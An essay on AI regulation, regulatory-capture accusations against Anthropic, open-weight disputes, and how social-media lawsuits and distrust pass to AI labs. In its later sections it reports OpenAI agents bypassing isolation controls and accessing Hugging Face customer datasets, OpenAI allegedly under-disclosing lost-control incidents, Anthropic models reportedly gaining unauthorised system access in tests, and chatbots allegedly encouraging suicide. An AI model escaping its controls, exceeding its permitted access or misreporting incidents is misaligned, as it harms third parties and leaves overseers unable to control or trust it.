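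Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. Its competitors opposed the law, which some people called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising make it hard to win customers from the leading brand. But health groups also supported the law, which banned most flavoured cigarettes and allowed the agency to restrict what went into the rest. A company can gain from a law that also protects the public, so the useful question about any proposal is who would bear the burden.

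### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked in June for binding rules that went beyond transparency. In September he called for a slower pace of development. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave the outline of a law, with five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the terms, which differ a good deal in who would bear the cost:

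| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of every frontier model, including those a lab uses only internally | All frontier labs, and the smaller ones most in proportion to revenue | Labs that already do this |
| Official tests, with power to stop a release or a training run | The labs with the strongest models | Labs a little way behind them |
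| Outside evaluators inside each lab | Labs that have none yet | Anthropic and OpenAI, which have already started |
| A wait before a much stronger model may help build the next one | Labs that rely most on AI for their research | Labs that rely on it less |
| Hold back models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | Labs with strong models and weak safety work | Labs with better safeguards |

The risk assessments and evaluators look most like Facebook's request. If they cost each lab $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which is about $67 billion at its recent rate, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up earning $200 million. Legislators can avoid most of this burden on small companies by exempting them, as New York does for developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

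The power to stop a training run, by contrast, would affect Anthropic or OpenAI first. Parekh thinks it is the most far-reaching idea in the essay. He calls it close to a licence to train, and notes that an agency could use it without showing imminent danger. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would be unlikely to propose it, unless it was confident that the agency would always approve its own models.

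The 90-day wait before a lab can use a powerful new model for research would probably hurt the leading lab more than it helps, provided everyone obeys the rule. Suppose one lab finishes a model in January and a rival finishes an equal one in March. Without the rule, the first lab could start using its model in January, and its lead would grow if AI speeds up research as much as these companies expect. With the rule, the labs would start in April and June, and the first would still be two months ahead. A lab outside the law's reach, in China for example, would catch up.

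Anthropic has begun to follow a much weaker version itself. According to Parekh's earlier post, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, it will wait 14 days, rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The shorter wait fits Jared Kaplan's argument in February against stopping while competitors raced ahead, and it suggests that without a law Anthropic will accept about a fifth of the wait it says is needed. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to hurt profits much.

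Amodei dropped one idea that would have cost his suppliers a lot. In September he suggested either limiting the computing power that labs use to improve their models or blocking models that became too capable for their safeguards. He now prefers the second option because it rewards a lab for making its models safer. Parekh notes that a limit on computing would have directly reduced demand for chips. It would presumably also have hurt Amazon and Google, which are Anthropic's cloud suppliers and investors. Amodei's reason is good and may be the whole explanation, but this is the point in his plan where his investors' interests and his own argument support the same choice.

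His plan leaves out the two things an industry seeking protection would want most. The federal law he proposes would mainly set a floor, so states could go further in most areas, and a company that followed it could still be sued. Hours after his essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published one calling for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Parekh observes that they gave the government no role and proposed no enforcement. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September. That is a real sacrifice, but without a law OpenAI alone decides when a pause ends.

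### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

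The charge is weak when applied to SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a month earlier. The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so most start-ups will never be subject to them. Sacks had a better case a year later, in October 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

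A rough calculation supports his objection to the threshold. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a developer needs about 7 million chip-hours to reach 10²⁵ calculations, which cost about $14 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, and more will reach the threshold each year as chips improve. California set its threshold ten times higher. Exempting companies with low revenue would remove most of the objection. Whether Anthropic accepts such an exemption would be a fairly good test of its motives.

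Sacks also has interests, because his venture firm invests in start-ups. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, rather than a system of official approval. Small companies would avoid the cost of complying in advance, but victims would bear their losses until a court awarded them compensation. That works tolerably for a faulty appliance but badly for a catastrophe that no company could afford to compensate. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, so the two men mainly disagree about whether anyone should be able to block a model before its release.

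Some of Amodei's critics would go further than he does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) noted that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting regulation. In his reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition leads to a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The November plan partly addresses his question by giving the final decision to a public agency. But an agency that starts with a bill written by Anthropic, and learns about the technology from its former employees, could still come to see the problem much as Anthropic does.

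### The dispute over open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned US policymakers about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and alter it. Amodei correctly argues that once developers release the weights, they can no longer withdraw the model, update its safeguards or cut off someone who misuses it. Supporters of open models see this as the advantage, because no company can control who uses the models or how.

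Both labs earn their money by selling access to models that they keep on computers they control. A free model of similar quality limits what they can charge, and the strongest free ones now come from China. OpenAI has warned specifically about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of someone else's. OpenAI has a direct commercial interest in stopping this, whatever the effect on safety. It does offer an open model and says it supports openness within a national framework, but Axios reports that it has not explained how the framework would work.

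Restrictions would do little harm to the two labs but a lot to other people. Start-ups would lose a cheap alternative to Claude and ChatGPT. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can examine and modify open models much more freely than closed ones. Advocates also fear that strict rules against distillation would apply to models whose makers had not copied anyone.

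Sacks's charge is most plausible here, but the details of a rule would matter more than who asked for it. A government could test every powerful model for the same dangers and allow any open model that passed to circulate. It might be fair to make the test harder for open models, since people can remove their safeguards. But a rule requiring every developer to be able to recall a model after release would ban all open weights, even for models too weak to do much harm, while OpenAI and Anthropic could comply without changing anything they sell.

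## How lawsuits and public distrust pass from social media to AI

Courts are already applying existing law to AI while legislators debate new rules. Lawyers who spent years suing social media companies over harm to young people now use similar arguments against chatbot makers. An AI company can face similar lawsuits and public distrust even if it shares no founder or investor with Meta, because a lawyer, juror or customer may think the two businesses are alike.

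### How a scandal reaches innocent firms

Skandia, a Swedish insurance company, went through three scandals in the early 2000s. In one, the press revealed that close relatives of its top managers were renting apartments at very low prices. Skandia also owned a mutual fund company, which had done nothing wrong. In a 2009 study, Stefan Jonsson, Henrich Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve examined how customers withdrew money from Swedish fund companies as the scandal spread. Greve explained on INSEAD Knowledge that customers punished Skandia's fund company and also fund companies owned by other, innocent insurers.

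The distrust spread among fund companies that customers could see were owned by insurers. This may have been reasonable, since customers couldn't see inside the fund companies and may have assumed that all insurers ran them in much the same way. By analogy, a scandal at Meta could hurt Google DeepMind, which also belongs to a large consumer technology company. The analogy is weaker for Anthropic. Amazon and Google own parts of it, but people who know it for its coding tools may not group it with Instagram.

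Companies can sometimes limit this kind of damage by working together. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in 2008 that accidents at American chemical firms had harmed other firms in the industry, and that the harm shrank after the industry set up a joint safety programme called Responsible Care. But King and Michael Lenox had found in an earlier study that its members did not reduce their pollution faster than other firms. AI labs that sign joint safety commitments might protect their reputations without becoming safer.

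People also generalise from one AI system to others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two online experiments. In the first, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a person or a chatbot. In one version the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work, and in the other it installed ordinary software. Those who read about the misconduct thought worse of other assistants of the same kind, and the effect was about as strong for people as for chatbots.

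In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the researchers gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs or all humans. One bad AI still lowered participants' opinion of AIs in general, but one bad person did not lower their opinion of humans in general. Participants judged AI systems in an invented story, not companies, so the experiment doesn't show that Anthropic loses customers when Grok misbehaves. It does suggest a source of distrust unrelated to a lab's founders or investors.

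### The two cases Meta lost in March 2026

In December 2023 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta under the state's consumer protection law. He accused the company of making deceptive statements about the safety of its platforms and of unconscionable trade practices that endangered children. The trial dealt mainly with sexual predators. On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had knowingly concealed information about child sexual exploitation, according to Good Morning America. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. *Landmark Verdicts Could Unleash New Legal Playbook Over Social Media Harms* (Lima-Strong, 2026) notes that the state had asked for more than $2 billion.

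The next day a Los Angeles jury decided a personal injury case against Meta and Google's YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, said features such as autoplay and infinite scroll had hooked her when she was younger and damaged her mental health. The jury found that both companies had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

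Plaintiffs, politicians and commentators soon called this social media's "big tobacco" moment. QOSHE's *AI’s ‘Big Tobacco’ Moment Is Coming* (2026), a repost of a column by John Herrman, explains that a new legal approach had finally worked and might lead to thousands more lawsuits. Jurors had also seen Meta employees' private messages, including one that said the company had to "bring them in as tweens" to "win big with teens". Internal documents had been just as damaging to the cigarette companies.

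The sums were tiny beside the hundreds of billions that tobacco companies agreed to pay American states. In August a judge decided the rest of New Mexico's case and found that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to rights that a whole community shares. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. With the jury's penalty, New Mexico's total was $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at about $60 billion.

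Later that month, Meta reached a far larger settlement with 47 states. Ortutay (2026) puts it at $17 billion in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, while Reuters reported up to $18 billion. Meta also agreed to set a hard cap on the time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day, stop push notifications during school hours, and strengthen age checks. Unlike the March verdicts, the settlement restricts some of the features that critics of engagement have complained about for years, though it is not a finding that Meta broke the law.

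The Los Angeles verdict isn't final either. The judge refused to overturn it in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta and Google had both appealed by mid-July. A higher court could still decide that KGM's lawyers should not have been allowed to bring the case in this form.

### How the design argument moved to chatbots

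For years, social media companies had defeated most lawsuits of this kind with Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. KGM's lawyers instead sued over the design of the apps. Users upload the videos on YouTube, but YouTube decided to play the next one automatically. Plaintiffs who make this argument treat an app much like a ladder or a car, and say a careful manufacturer would have chosen a safer design or warned people about the danger.

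In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, using an argument already made against social media companies. She alleged that it had released a defective product that made children dependent on it. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself at 14 after months of intimate conversations with one of the app's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She allowed the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of proper age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

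Garcia had also sued Google because of its close ties to Character.AI and its founders. Conway let those claims continue because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology for the product and knew of the danger. This is a rare example of ties between a big tech company and an AI start-up creating legal risk. The big tech company risked liability for the start-up's conduct, though, while critics usually worry about the reverse. Owning shares alone would not have been enough, since American law seldom holds shareholders liable for what a company does. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would therefore not make Amazon responsible if someone sued over harm from Claude.

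In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that it did so because of how OpenAI designed GPT-4o. Seven more lawsuits followed that November, four over suicides and three over severe mental health crises. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that also sues Meta with a similar argument about product design, helped bring these seven cases and Garcia's.

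On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, and that more than 20 lawsuits were then pending against OpenAI.

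### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over a different kind of harm. His complaint centres on the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. His most damaging allegation, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If Bonta can prove this, OpenAI's published reports will look much less candid than they did in October.

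Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet. It said that it was strengthening its safeguards and that the incident had not affected customer data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets, so OpenAI presumably meant its own customers.

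The legal grounds resemble those New Mexico used against Meta. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and he wants a court to end what he calls a public nuisance. He seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, plus any profits from the alleged violations.

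How the court counts violations could matter more than the penalty for each one. In a separate case about Facebook users' privacy, New Mexico jurors found 43,899,720 violations, which at $5,000 each would have cost Meta about $219 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge reduced this to $25 billion in October. If a California court decided that OpenAI had misled ten million people and counted each person as a violation, the maximum penalty would also be $25 billion for each defendant. If the court instead counted misleading statements and found only a few dozen, the penalty would be trivial.

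The table shows where the main cases stood in early December 2026. The claims in the suits over deaths and the two state suits against OpenAI are still allegations.

| Case | Main claims | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta, over child safety | Deceiving users; public nuisance | Meta lost before a jury ($375 million) and a judge ($567 million), and said it would appeal |
| KGM against Meta and YouTube | Negligent design; failure to warn | The companies lost ($6 million) and appealed |
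| Garcia against Character.AI and Google | Defective design | Settled without a verdict |
| Raine and other families against OpenAI | Defective design; failure to warn | No verdict by June, when Stan counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI |
| Florida against OpenAI | Dangerous product | Filed in June |
| California against OpenAI | Misleading the public; public nuisance | Filed in November |

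### Why Section 230 fits chatbots poorly

Under Section 230, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher of information that another person or company provided. Anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. Facebook is therefore protected when a stranger posts dangerous advice on it, because the stranger is the provider. OpenAI may not be protected when ChatGPT writes such advice, because OpenAI trained the model that composed the words.

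Elon Musk's company runs both a social network, X, and a chatbot, Grok. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on X, Section 230 protects the company because somebody else provided the lie. The company will have trouble making that argument if Grok generates the same false claim when the user asks about the neighbour.

Chatbot makers have some grounds for claiming protection under Section 230, which OpenAI cited among its defences in the Raine case. A company could say that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, much as a search engine shows extracts from other websites, or that the user's request produced the harmful text. This defence is most convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, and least convincing when it tells a lonely teenager that it loves him, because nobody else wrote that to him.

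Stan writes that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but Conway's ruling in the best-known case, Garcia, was not based on Section 230. Character.AI had relied on free speech. In 2023, during a Supreme Court hearing about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect text generated by AI, but the Court did not decide the point. Chatbot makers therefore probably have weaker legal protection than social media companies, though no one can yet say how much weaker.

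Plaintiffs may have better evidence against AI labs than against social media companies. A lawyer suing OpenAI can often show the jury the user's entire conversation with the chatbot, while a lawyer suing Instagram has to work out which of thousands of posts affected a child.

### Causation and free speech

The companies mainly deny that they caused the harm. After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. In the Raine case, OpenAI replied that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

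Suicide usually has several causes, and many people talk to a chatbot because they are already unwell. A lawsuit over one death also can't show whether ChatGPT prevents more suicides than it contributes to. But under California law, a defendant can be liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if there were other causes. And however often ChatGPT recommended a helpline, it could still have contributed to the death if, as the family alleges, it undermined that advice in the same conversations.

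The companies' other defense is free speech. In the week after the March verdicts, Meta's head of communications, Andy Stone, reshared posts that called the Los Angeles decision a "blow against free speech" and disputed the comparison with tobacco on the grounds that nicotine is a chemical, while social media delivers speech. Character.AI similarly argued that the First Amendment protects what its characters say, because users have a right to receive it. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

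This defence may be stronger for chatbots than for social media. A court can order Instagram to remove infinite scroll without changing any posts. But a chatbot's flattery consists of sentences, so a ruling against that design choice would also restrict what the company may let the chatbot say. Conway avoided this problem by concentrating on features such as age checks. Plaintiffs who blame GPT-4o's personality will find it harder to avoid. The labs' own products write the words, which weakens the labs' protection under Section 230 but strengthens their claim that they may choose those words.

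### What the other labs have been sued for

Lawsuits against the remaining labs also arise from what each company did. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. The judge had ruled that training Claude on books could be lawful but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The piracy had no connection with user engagement or with Anthropic's investors.

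xAI faced lawsuits and a Californian investigation in January 2026 after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women without their consent. In March a father sued Google, alleging that Gemini had encouraged the delusions that led to his son's suicide. Google doesn't show advertisements in the Gemini app, so the advertising incentive behind the complaints about YouTube can't directly explain what he alleges.

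Lawyers can very easily reuse legal theories from social media cases against AI companies, but courts can't hold Anthropic liable for harm Facebook caused. Anthropic could still face a less sympathetic jury, though. One of the Los Angeles jurors told reporters, "We wanted them to feel it," and Herrman thought that both juries seemed fed up with companies that claimed to be careful about young people. Jurors who feel that way about Meta may well be less patient with an AI company that also claims to be careful.

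### What surveys say about trust

Several organisations published surveys in 2025 on whether people trust companies with AI. The Pew Research Center asked about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asked about trust in businesses to use it responsibly. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, asked teenagers about major technology companies. Oxford University's Reuters Institute asked about individual chatbots by name.

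| Survey | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, published April 2025 | 5,410 US adults, in August 2024 | 59% had little or no confidence |
| Gallup and Bentley, May 2025 | About 3,000 US adults | 31% had some or a lot of trust |
| Common Sense Media, published January 2025 | Just over 1,000 US teenagers | 64% did not trust the companies to care about young people's wellbeing; 47% did not trust their decisions about AI |
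| Reuters Institute, summer 2025 | About 12,000 adults in six countries | 29% trusted ChatGPT, 18% Gemini, 12% Microsoft's Copilot and 12% Meta AI |

Only the teenagers judged the same companies on both AI and wellbeing, and they trusted them more on AI. This may mean that distrust from social media had not fully passed to AI. But the companies had their worst publicity on wellbeing, so the gap doesn't show that teenagers set aside the companies' social media record when judging them on AI.

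An older Pew survey of adults, from 2023, came closer to comparing the two industries. About 77% had little or no trust in the leaders of social media companies to admit mistakes and take responsibility for misusing data. Among those who had heard of AI, 70% had little or no trust in companies to make responsible decisions about using it in their products. The levels are similar, but the questions differ too much for the seven-point gap to mean much.

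The share of Americans who told Gallup they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while dozens of states were suing Meta. The spillover theory doesn't predict that rise. Many people started using chatbots in those two years, and their own experience may have influenced them more than news about Instagram.

Pew also put its question to about 1,000 AI experts, and 55% had little or no confidence in the companies, nearly the same share as among the public. Experts know that Anthropic and Meta are different businesses, so their answers suggest that people can distrust AI companies for reasons other than confusing them with Facebook.

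### Whether the public tells the labs apart

Most of these surveys don't show whether distrust passes from social media to AI, because their questions covered "companies" or "businesses" in general, which includes a bank with a chatbot on its website. The exception is the Reuters Institute's survey, in which people trusted ChatGPT, from a company that began outside big tech, more than twice as often as Meta AI, which Meta had put in front of billions of users. This is consistent with Meta's chatbot having inherited Meta's reputation.

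The survey also supports an explanation based on name recognition. People rarely say they trust a product they have never heard of, and ChatGPT was by far the best known. Copilot scored no better than Meta AI, although Microsoft has had nothing like Meta's years of scandals over children and privacy. Far fewer people had heard of Claude, so in 2025 most of the public had no opinion of Anthropic based on its investors or conduct.

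Some customers tell the labs apart when a dispute makes the difference obvious. After the Pentagon row, some left ChatGPT for Claude, and Anthropic's backing from Amazon and Google evidently didn't put them off. But people who switch chatbots over a military contract follow the news more closely than most, and they are a small part of the public from which jurors are drawn.

All four surveys from 2025 also predate the March verdicts, the attack on Hugging Face and California's suit. If a survey in 2027 finds less trust in AI companies, it will be hard to tell whether social media's defeats in court or OpenAI's own incidents were responsible. To separate such causes, researchers could randomly assign people to learn either that Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic or that some of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during its tests, then ask everyone how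 much they trust the company. If the news about ownership lowered trust in Anthropic as much as the news about its models, that would be good evidence of an inherited reputation.
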